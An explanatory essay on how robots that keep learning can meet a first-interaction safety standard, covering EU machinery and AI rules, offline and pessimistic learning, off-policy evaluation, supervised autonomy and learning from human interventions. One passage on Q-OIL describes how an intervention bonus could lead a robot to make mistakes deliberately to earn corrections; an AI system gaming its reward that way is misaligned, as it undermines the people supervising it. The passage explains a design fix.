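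*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) accounts for such bad luck by counting the rewards that the robot actually receives. But baseline handovers can also fail through bad luck. If "0.8" means that the baseline succeeds 80% of the time, ten baseline handovers produce seven successes or fewer about 32% of the time, which is below the 7.2 that the limit requires. The robot would then break the constraint without trying anything new. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline earns the same reward every time, which is true of few handover tasks.

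*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that when one action affects the next, returning to the baseline policy may not immediately increase the budget. For example, if an odd handover has made someone wary, even the familiar handover may go badly for a while. The paper also acknowledges that an algorithm may satisfy its constraint on long-run average reward and still perform quite poorly in practice.

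Conservative exploration therefore limits the total loss from a robot's experiments, which matters to a company with many customers. To meet the first-interaction requirement, the robot would need a limit on the probability of a bad outcome for each person, and a baseline that already stays within that limit.

### Whose minimum standard

Someone has to choose the minimum, and one standard is unlikely to suit everyone. A factory worker has training and may not mind a robot that stops abruptly, but usually cannot refuse to work with it. A child may enjoy seeing a robot drop a toy but cannot judge whether its arm is dangerous. A patient may have fragile skin and depend on the robot for a meal. An adult who volunteers for a study has agreed to some clumsiness and can leave.

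People's reactions also vary with the task. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made errors while bathing people in bed or feeding them. Younger adults' trust fell when the bathing errors began, then returned to its starting level even though the errors continued. In the feeding task, their trust fell and stayed lower. Older participants showed no statistically significant change in trust during feeding, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

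These results are evidence against a single standard, but the standard can't be based on trust either. People who regain their trust in a robot that is still making mistakes may have learned that the mistakes are harmless, or may just have got used to them. A clinician would want to know which before letting the robot bathe someone with poor skin sensation.

The robot also cannot learn a person's own minimum standard before the first interaction. Others have to set it, which is a reason to start with a standard that would suit the most vulnerable likely user. The robot can then relax that standard when the person asks for something faster or bolder, though it will seem slow to most people at first.

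### Introducing the robot as a learner

One objection is that the requirement is too strict. People put up with mistakes from trainees, so they might put up with them from a robot introduced as a learner. Introducing the robot this way would lower m below the level of its early behaviour.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) gives this idea some indirect support. The researchers varied how competent a robot was and how easily people could tell from its movements what it was about to do. They expected people's corrections to follow their trust in the robot, but found strong evidence of the opposite. They suggest that people expect a lot of a highly competent robot and step in at any sign that it may fall short. If so, people might be more patient with a robot they expect less of.

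The evidence has three weaknesses. The researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results. The participants formed their expectations from the robot's behaviour, and expectations set by an introduction may work differently. The participants also supervised and corrected the robot rather than working with it as partners affected by its mistakes.

In the same study, participants were more likely to miss corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. A robot that treats silence as approval would therefore get its least reliable feedback in the early interactions, when it has learned the least.

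A robot can also manage expectations by admitting its mistakes. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust when the robot acknowledged its errors, and people remained willing to work with it again. But trust depended on how many errors they had seen. Final trust scores were mostly high after two or fewer errors. After three or four, they largely overlapped with the scores from before the experiment, and after five or more they had moved lower. Acknowledging errors seems to help when there are only a few, but it doesn't seem to make up for many.

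Neither study compares a robot introduced as a learner with the same robot introduced as finished, so the objection remains plausible but unproven. Such an experiment would have to follow people for weeks, because patience with a trainee usually depends on seeing progress.

Even a favourable result would help only with some kinds of mistake. An introduction can make a slow or awkward handover acceptable, because much of the harm is disappointment, but it cannot make a hot coffee spill less likely to burn someone. It also reaches only the people who hear it, and a robot in someone's home will meet visitors who did not.

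### European rules for machines that keep learning

Law sets part of the minimum whatever users would tolerate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has specific rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". In the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, they include the following:

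- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from the machine's intended evolution, if they are foreseeable when it goes on the market.
- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during a "learning phase".
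- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators "what it is going to do and why".

Like the first-interaction requirement, these rules protect people both during and after the machine's learning. A good record on other days does not excuse a hazard. A robot with a fixed safety filter and a limited set of movements could still explore within those limits. The duty to explain planned actions may be harder to meet, since an exploring robot often tries an action only because it has not tried it enough before.

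The regulation makes the safety requirements mandatory, but where the state of the art cannot meet them, manufacturers must come as close as possible. It doesn't set an acceptable probability of failure. It also doesn't define "self-evolving", so a robot that adjusts one speed setting for each user might or might not count.

The regulation is also mostly about injury. Manufacturers must reduce operators' discomfort and psychological stress to the minimum possible, but the regulation defines operators as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, which does not clearly include a patient whom a robot is bathing. A more general clause requires manufacturers to adapt how they prevent psychological stress to human-machine interaction, but does not set an acceptable level of stress. The regulation may not cover some domestic robots, because it excludes household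 appliances that fall under the European rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

Planned learning does not necessarily invalidate a machine's approval. The regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety enough to require certain new protective measures. It is less clear whether planning for a robot to learn counts as foreseeing every odd grip it discovers.

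Safety components face stricter checks if their behaviour evolves through machine learning. An outside body must assess them, according to a summary by the European Parliament. This gives manufacturers a reason to let the robot's policy learn but use a fixed safety filter to check its actions.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". It requires developers to prevent or minimise feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort the data it receives later. A robot that drives away dissatisfied users and then learns only from those who remain could be such a loop. However, the provision does not limit how badly a system may perform while it learns.

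In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in its Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those requirements, including Article 15, do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis of the change, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

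Until the Commission adopts those requirements, nobody can tell what a robot that learns from its users will have to do to meet them. The amended Act does exclude some learners from its high-risk rules for safety components. AI used only for user assistance, convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The rules would probably not cover a program that chooses how fast a shopping-mall guide robot speaks, but they would probably cover one that steers a hot mug towards a face. A learner behind a reliable filter is harder to classify, because its failure endangers someone only if the filter fails too.

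Under the new Article 60a, member states may also allow manufacturers to test AI-enabled machinery in real-world conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The stated purpose is to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The article leaves open whether manufacturers may also use these trials to let robots learn by trial and error.

### Research studies and ethics review

Researchers have more freedom than manufacturers. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act also exempts systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act separately exempts testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world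 conditions. A robot that spends six weeks in a family's home is not in a laboratory, so researchers cannot assume that the machinery exclusion covers it.

Where these exemptions apply, much of the protection for participants comes from ethics review. A committee typically asks whether the risks are justified, whether participants understand them, and whether they can stop without penalty. Learning robots fit this process poorly because the committee approves the study before the robot has learned anything. The committee can examine the robot's available actions, its force and speed limits, and the rule for ending a session, but not the policy the robot will be using in the third week.

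Consent has limits too. If an adult agrees to fifty handovers of uncertain quality, researchers can reasonably accept more awkwardness or wasted time. That agreement does not cover a colleague who walks past the robot's arm or a grandchild who visits during a home trial. When a parent gives permission for a young child, the child is still the one exposed to the robot's mistakes, so researchers also have to watch for signs that the child wants to stop but cannot say so.

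## Ways for a robot to learn within the requirement

A robot can meet the first-interaction requirement and still learn if its worst trials happen away from its users, or if someone stops those trials in time. Exploration then usually burdens the people whose earlier interactions supplied the data, or a supervisor who has to watch the robot.

### Learning from recorded interactions

With offline learning, the robot's first user doesn't have to sit through its practice. The main difficulty is judging actions that nobody recorded.

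Suppose a log contains handovers that last eight seconds, with an average reward of 0.5, and handovers that last five seconds, with an average of 0.6. A neural network fitted to this log may extend the trend and predict a reward of 0.7 for a two-second handover. But people flinch when a mug comes at them that fast, and the handover earns 0.1. An online learner would try it once or twice and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, so its finished policy chooses the two-second handover every time.

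The same thing happens when the errors are random. Suppose ten unrecorded handovers are all worth 0.5, and the robot's estimates of them scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65, because the robot picks whichever handover it has overestimated most. Q-learning then uses this highest estimate to update the values of earlier actions, which spreads the error to them.

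Pessimistic methods correct for this by lowering the value of actions with little data behind them. A simple version is

$$\text{pessimistic value} = \text{average reward} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of records of the action. With c = 0.5, a familiar handover that averaged 0.60 over 100 records gets 0.55, and an unusual one that averaged 0.70 over four records gets 0.45, so the robot keeps to the familiar one. An optimistic explorer would add the same amounts instead of subtracting them, get 0.65 and 0.95, and try the unusual handover. Optimism makes sense for a robot that can find out whether it was wrong, and pessimism for one that can't.

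Counting records does not work when the state includes camera images, because no two images are identical. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the quantity that the network minimises in training:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first average covers actions the policy might choose, the second covers actions in the dataset D, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training pushes the first average down and the second up, so an action keeps a high value only if the dataset supports it. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as penalising high values for actions outside the dataset. Another method, implicit Q-learning, avoids the problem by learning values only for actions in the dataset.

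Pessimism suits the first-interaction requirement because it keeps the new policy close to behaviour that people have already experienced. But if every recorded handover was the same, the robot can only learn to repeat it. To learn something better, it needs records of varied handovers, so some earlier users will have received worse ones.

### Estimating how a new policy would do

Designers would like to know how good a new policy is before anyone meets it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data that a different policy collected. The most direct method, importance sampling, gives each recorded interaction a weight:

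$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the records and π is the new policy. The estimate is the average, over all the records, of each record's weight times its return.

Suppose the old policy chose a slow handover 80% of the time and a fast one 20% of the time, and the new policy always chooses the fast one. Each fast handover in the records gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each slow one gets a weight of 0. If 200 of 1,000 recorded handovers were fast and 140 of those succeeded, the estimated success rate for the new policy is 5 × 140/1,000 = 70%, which matches the observed rate for fast handovers.

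Importance sampling becomes unreliable when an interaction consists of many actions. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always picks a particular one. On average, only one record in 1,024 (2¹⁰) matches the new policy throughout, and each matching record has a weight of 1,024. With 1,024 records, there is a 37% chance that none match, in which case the estimated success rate is zero. If two match and both succeeded, the estimate is 200%. Collecting 100 matching records would take about 102,400 interactions, or 28 years at ten a day.

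Importance sampling also can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took. Off-policy evaluation therefore needs some earlier exploration, although researchers can test many policies on a single well-chosen set of records.

Other methods reduce the scatter by predicting rewards with a model, but their estimates will be wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights, and with enough data they give the right answer if either the model or the weights are accurate.

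### Choosing what the robot should observe

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used off-policy estimates of return to choose a learner's states and rewards. They trained an offline policy with CQL for each candidate set of states and kept the set whose policy had the highest estimated return. They also looked for the reward function that best separated the estimated returns of a good policy and a bad one.

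They first checked the estimates on six policies for a spacecraft-landing computer game, where they could measure the true returns by playing.

| Policy | True return | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best online policy | 139 | 63.0 | 9,245 |
| Best offline policy | 119 | 67.6 | 9,247 |
| Average offline policy | −9 | 65.1 | 9,241 |
| Average online policy | −113 | 59.4 | 9,237 |
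| Random choice | −154 | 53.4 | 9,226 |
| Worst offline policy | −211 | 59.5 | 9,229 |

Fitted Q-evaluation learns a value function for the new policy from the records. Both methods correctly ranked the three offline policies against each other, and did the same for the other three. Across all six, however, importance sampling ranked the best policy third, and fitted Q-evaluation reversed two neighbouring pairs. Neither method's estimates were close to the true returns, and one estimate was 9,247 for a true value of 119. Such estimates can help designers choose between policies, but they are too inaccurate to show whether a policy is above the minimum set by the first-interaction requirement.

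The choice of states worked well in the game. The researchers' estimates correctly favoured the original states, whose policy scored 231, over a version with two irrelevant variables (94) and a version without the spacecraft's position (−15). The test of rewards was much weaker, because the average difference between good and bad policies was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

Singh and colleagues then applied the method to a NASA simulator in which a person does four jobs at once: tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio instructions. The "robot" was software that could take over one job at a time. The data came from nine people in an earlier study. The estimated return was higher when the states combined the jobs' current status with physiological signals such as heart rate. Adding an estimate of the person's workload raised the return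 only slightly, so the researchers left workload out.

In a new test with nineteen people, users responded to the gauges in 9.1 seconds on average with the offline agent and 12.4 seconds with a simple rule-based agent. But fuel management failed 10% of the time with the offline agent and 5% with the rule-based one. So a policy with a high estimated return was worse than simple rules at part of the task, and a designer relying on the overall estimate would not have noticed.

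### Asking a supervisor before acting

In supervised autonomy, the robot shows a supervisor what it is about to do, and the supervisor can stop it. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues used a version called SPARC to teach a robot to support children in an educational game (*From Evaluating to Teaching*).

1. The robot proposes an action on the teacher's screen.
2. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out the action.
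3. The teacher can cancel the proposal, and can choose a different action at any time.
4. The robot learns from these decisions and improves its proposals.
5. As the proposals get better, the teacher steps in less often and control passes gradually to the robot.

The robot can make bad proposals on its first day, but the child sees only the proposals that the teacher allows. The quality of the first interaction therefore depends mostly on the teacher.

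The robot in the study could choose among 655 actions, such as moving a game piece, encouraging the child or repeating the rules, and its state had 210 dimensions. The teacher taught it during 25 interactions with children, about an hour and a half in total. Trying each action 353 times would instead take more than 231,000 trials. The teacher avoided nearly all of that search because she already knew which actions made sense. She also marked which features of the game had led to each choice, so the robot could learn more from each example.

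Afterwards, the robot acted alone and used each type of action about as often as it had under supervision. Senft and colleagues also report a similar effect on the children, though they had not yet published the final results. Matching the teacher's overall proportions is limited evidence of good teaching, because a robot could encourage children as often as the teacher did and still pick the wrong moments. The study also had only one teacher.

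Her work was demanding because she had to judge the proposals while following the game, and she reported making a few errors. She could delete a bad example from the robot's data, but the robot had no way to apologise to the child or otherwise make up for a wrong action. By the last sessions she had begun to trust the robot, though never fully.

A tired teacher is a particular risk when the robot treats silence as approval. Suppose one proposal in five is bad and the teacher misses one bad proposal in twenty. Then the robot carries out a bad proposal 1% of the time, and in a session with a hundred proposals there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once. Requiring explicit approval would prevent these lapses but make the robot slower and the teacher's work harder.

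Some tasks also happen too fast for a supervisor to approve the robot's actions first. A supervisor can check the angle at which a robot plans to offer a mug, but not how hard it should grip at the instant the person pulls. Senft and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car, where waiting for approval could cause a crash, and so could braking unnecessarily.

### Correcting the robot while it acts

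In much recent work, the robot acts on its own and a supervisor takes over when something goes wrong. The best-known method is HIL-SERL, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A supervisor first demonstrates the task, often about 20 times. The robot then practises while the supervisor watches, ready to steer the arm with a small hand controller.

The supervisor's corrections enter the training data as ordinary steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot's own steps in one store and the supervisor's in another, and each round of training draws equally from both. If the supervisor controls 5% of the steps, and the initial demonstrations are not counted, the robot trains on each of the supervisor's steps 19 times as often as on each of its own. A few minutes of help can therefore have a large effect on the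 policy.

A correction shows that the supervisor disliked what the robot was doing, and treating it as just another example loses this information. Mo and colleagues therefore store both the action the supervisor took and the action the robot would have taken at each moment of a takeover. Training moves the policy towards the supervisor's action and away from the robot's, but less strongly once the robot's action looks as good as the supervisor's.

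*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the value of up to ten robot actions before each human takeover. It also learns which actions are close to those a human would choose. The robot can improve on the human within that region, but training pushes the policy back if it strays outside. This "fence" keeps most exploration near sensible behaviour, but it works through training and, unlike a safety filter, does not block an action the robot is about to take.

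*Q-OIL* gives the robot extra reward for steps the supervisor controls. In ordinary Q-learning, this bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that led to the correction, so the robot would learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected. For example, if the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the mistake just before the correction gains 0.45 in value. The method prevents this by keeping two value estimates. The robot chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus, but the values of later states come from the one that leaves it out.

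### What a supervisor's silence means

A supervisor also provides information by not stepping in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the probability of an intervention as

$$P(\text{intervene})=\Phi\left(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\hat a_r)\right]-c\right)$$

where a_h is what the supervisor would do, â_r is what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 1. If the supervisor's own action is worth 2 more than the one they expect from the robot, they take over with a probability of 84%. If the two are worth the same, the probability is 16%. Leaving the robot alone is therefore evidence that its behaviour was adequate.

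The model realistically assumes that the supervisor decides whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, because there is rarely time for an arm to signal each action in advance. But in the *Q-OIL* data from eight supervisors, the value of the robot's current action differed little between the moments when people took over and those when they didn't. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while, so a lack of intervention may mean only that the supervisor is still waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

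The same person may step in at different times when watching the same mistake again. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second, and for one of them 13% differed by over 3.3 seconds. This variation is a problem for methods that treat the actions just before a takeover as mistakes. Luo and colleagues' robot acts ten times a second, so ten actions cover only the last second. If the supervisor hesitates for three seconds, training may treat the robot's attempts to recover as mistakes and miss the original one.

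Zhang and colleagues respond by having the robot learn the range of possible returns for each action, not only the average. The robot compares several actions and picks the one that does best in unlucky cases, which steers its exploration away from likely takeovers. Its success rate was 22% higher than that of an earlier method that treated every intervention as a precise signal of failure.

### How fast supervised robots learn

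Training times are now short for many tasks with objects.

| Study | Task | New method | HIL-SERL in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Five tasks, from pushing a block to routing cables | 92–100% success, passing 90% in 18 to 63 minutes | 0–17% success |
| Mo and colleagues | Pressing a bell, pushing a ball, moving a sandbag | 100%, 70% and 68% success | 98%, 36% and 16% success |
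| *Max-Q Selective Imitation* | Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 99% success after 30 minutes | 100% success after about 5 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Inserting a plug or a USB connector | 100% success after 8 minutes | 100% success |

HIL-SERL's results range from complete failure to complete success, which shows how much these comparisons depend on the set-up. In Luo and colleagues' plug task, the robot had to pick up the plug from a table, and attempts started from random positions. In Liu and colleagues' task, the robot already held the plug and nothing varied between attempts. Each group also ran HIL-SERL on its own hardware and had more reason to tune its own method. The results are good evidence that a supervised robot can learn a manipulation task in about an hour, but weaker evidence about which method is best.

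*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* compares six methods and reports, for each one, the same success rate on the real robot as in its simulated peg-insertion test. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the 30-minute result needs independent confirmation.

None of these tasks involved a partner. The supervisor stood clear of the arm, and a mistake led to a failed attempt or a reset. With a partner, these corrections would often come too late, because the supervisor reacts after the robot has started to go wrong. If an arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second and the supervisor takes half a second to react, the arm travels about 12 centimetres before the correction begins. If the partner is reaching for a mug, that could be far enough to turn an awkward handover into a knock on the wrist. A safety filter could prevent the knock, but the handover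 would still be awkward.

A human partner would also make it harder to do without a supervisor. Liu and colleagues replace human corrections with automatic ones based on a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, a planner brings it back to within 5 millimetres. If the arm gets stuck near the object, it returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. This almost eliminates human labour, and on five of six tasks the robot learned at least as fast as with HIL-SERL. But the method depends on the socket staying in the same place. A person's hand moves between attempts and in response to the arm, so following a path that was correct in the demonstration may make the robot hit the person's fingers on a later attempt.

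### Pretraining followed by small changes

A robot can also learn most of its behaviour beforehand, from records or simulated people, and change only a little once it is in use. One way to do this is to keep the pretrained policy fixed and learn a limited correction:

$$a = a_{\text{pretrained}} + \delta,\qquad |\delta|\le\varepsilon$$

If the pretrained policy offers the mug 40 centimetres from the person and ε is 5 centimetres, the robot may try any distance from 35 to 45 centimetres. It meets the first-interaction requirement if every distance in that range is acceptable to the person. A smaller ε makes this more likely but limits how much the robot can learn.

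Similar corrections already work in supervised training and navigation. *Q-OIL* used such a correction to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After training with human interventions, the two-armed robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%. The navigation robot in the survey by Tang and colleagues also learned with such a correction. Navigation is promising because a pretrained robot can often change its route slightly without inconveniencing anyone.

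Small changes can quickly improve a robot's success rate if people differ. Suppose again that half of all users succeed with handover A 80% of the time and with B 60%, and the other half do the reverse. A robot that gives everyone A succeeds 70% of the time on average. One that tries each handover ten times with every user also averages 70% during those twenty trials. It will then pick the better handover for about five people in six, raising the average success rate to about 77%. During the trials, however, people who do better with A have on average two more failures than if the robot had always used A, while those who do better with B have two fewer.

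### An agent that kept learning with its user

The nineteen-person test by Singh and colleagues gives some direct evidence about continued learning. Each participant had one 52.5-minute session with the rule-based agent. In another session of the same length, about half interacted with the fixed offline agent, and the rest interacted with a version that started from the same policy but kept learning from them.

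| Average result | Rules | Offline agent | Agent that kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in watching the gauges | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Failures in answering the radio | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Failures in managing fuel | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Trust during the session (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I can rely on the AI", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.66 | 4.00 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 61 | 56 | 65 |

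Continued learning helped with the radio but hurt with the gauges, and both differences from the offline agent were statistically significant. People trusted the offline agent more during the work, but afterwards they rated the learning agent as more reliable. They also found the learning agent more tiring to work with. Singh and colleagues suggest that changes during the session may have disrupted people's timing and made the agent harder to predict.

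The study concludes that the offline agent consistently did better on trust. The ratings during the session fit this conclusion, but the questionnaires afterwards do not, because agreement with "I trust the AI" was almost the same for all three agents. The comparison is also rough, because different people used the two agents and each group had only about ten members. The session lasted less than an hour, which may have been too short for the benefits of adaptation to appear.

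Still, the study shows that further learning can do harm even when the starting policy works reasonably well. Users saw worse results on one of their jobs, though nobody was in physical danger because the agent only operated software. Limiting how far the policy could change, or returning to the offline policy when results got worse, might have prevented some of the loss.

### Learning across a fleet

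Robots of the same type can pool their data and learn from each other's experience. A thousand robots could finish the year-long test of ten behaviours in less than nine hours, and each household would contribute three or four trials.

A fleet of robots can collect enough trials, but those trials still happen in people's homes. The fleet can avoid deliberate exploration by recording its normal behaviour and the corrections people make anyway. Its designers can then train a new policy offline and send it back to the robots. The data will contain less variety, so the policy will improve more slowly.

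Pooling also spreads mistakes. If an update causes one extra failure in every 200 handovers, a fleet making 10,000 handovers a day will have 50 extra failures daily. Releasing the update to ten robots first would expose far fewer people, but if those robots make only 100 handovers a day in total, there would be just one extra failure every two days on average. Designers could easily mistake that for chance and release the update to the whole fleet.

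The robot may also need to learn locally for someone with an unusual grip or a hand tremor. It can keep these personal adjustments separate from the shared policy so that they do not affect other households.

### How the methods compare

| Method | First interaction | Adaptation to one person | Human labour | Who bears the cost of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learning | As good as the records allow | None until retraining | Collecting varied records | People in the records |
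| Supervised autonomy | As good as the supervisor | Good if the supervisor knows the person | Constant attention at first | Mostly the supervisor |
| Learning from interventions | Mistakes begin before anyone corrects them | Possible, but untested with partners in these studies | Constant attention, or a reliable automatic substitute | The supervisor and any partner |
| Pretraining with small changes | As good as the pretrained policy | Moderate | Mostly before deployment | Earlier users or simulated people, then the user |
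| Fleet learning | As good as the shared policy | Little without local changes | Checking data and updates | All users, in small shares |

Supervised autonomy fits the requirement best in social tasks, where the robot can wait a moment for approval and a knowledgeable supervisor is available. For close physical work, a pretrained policy with small changes seems more realistic, because a supervisor can't approve every movement in time. This approach also needs a reliable filter and good evidence that the whole range of permitted changes is acceptable.

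Labour limits how much supervision is practical. If an hour and a half of teaching produces a policy that a thousand robots can share, and each robot has one user, the teaching takes about five seconds per user. If each user also needs half an hour of supervised adaptation, that adds 500 hours. A designer can reduce this by supervising only the first few sessions, or only the users whom the shared policy serves badly. The second option requires the robot to recognise those users from few interactions, and they may be the least willing to stay for more.
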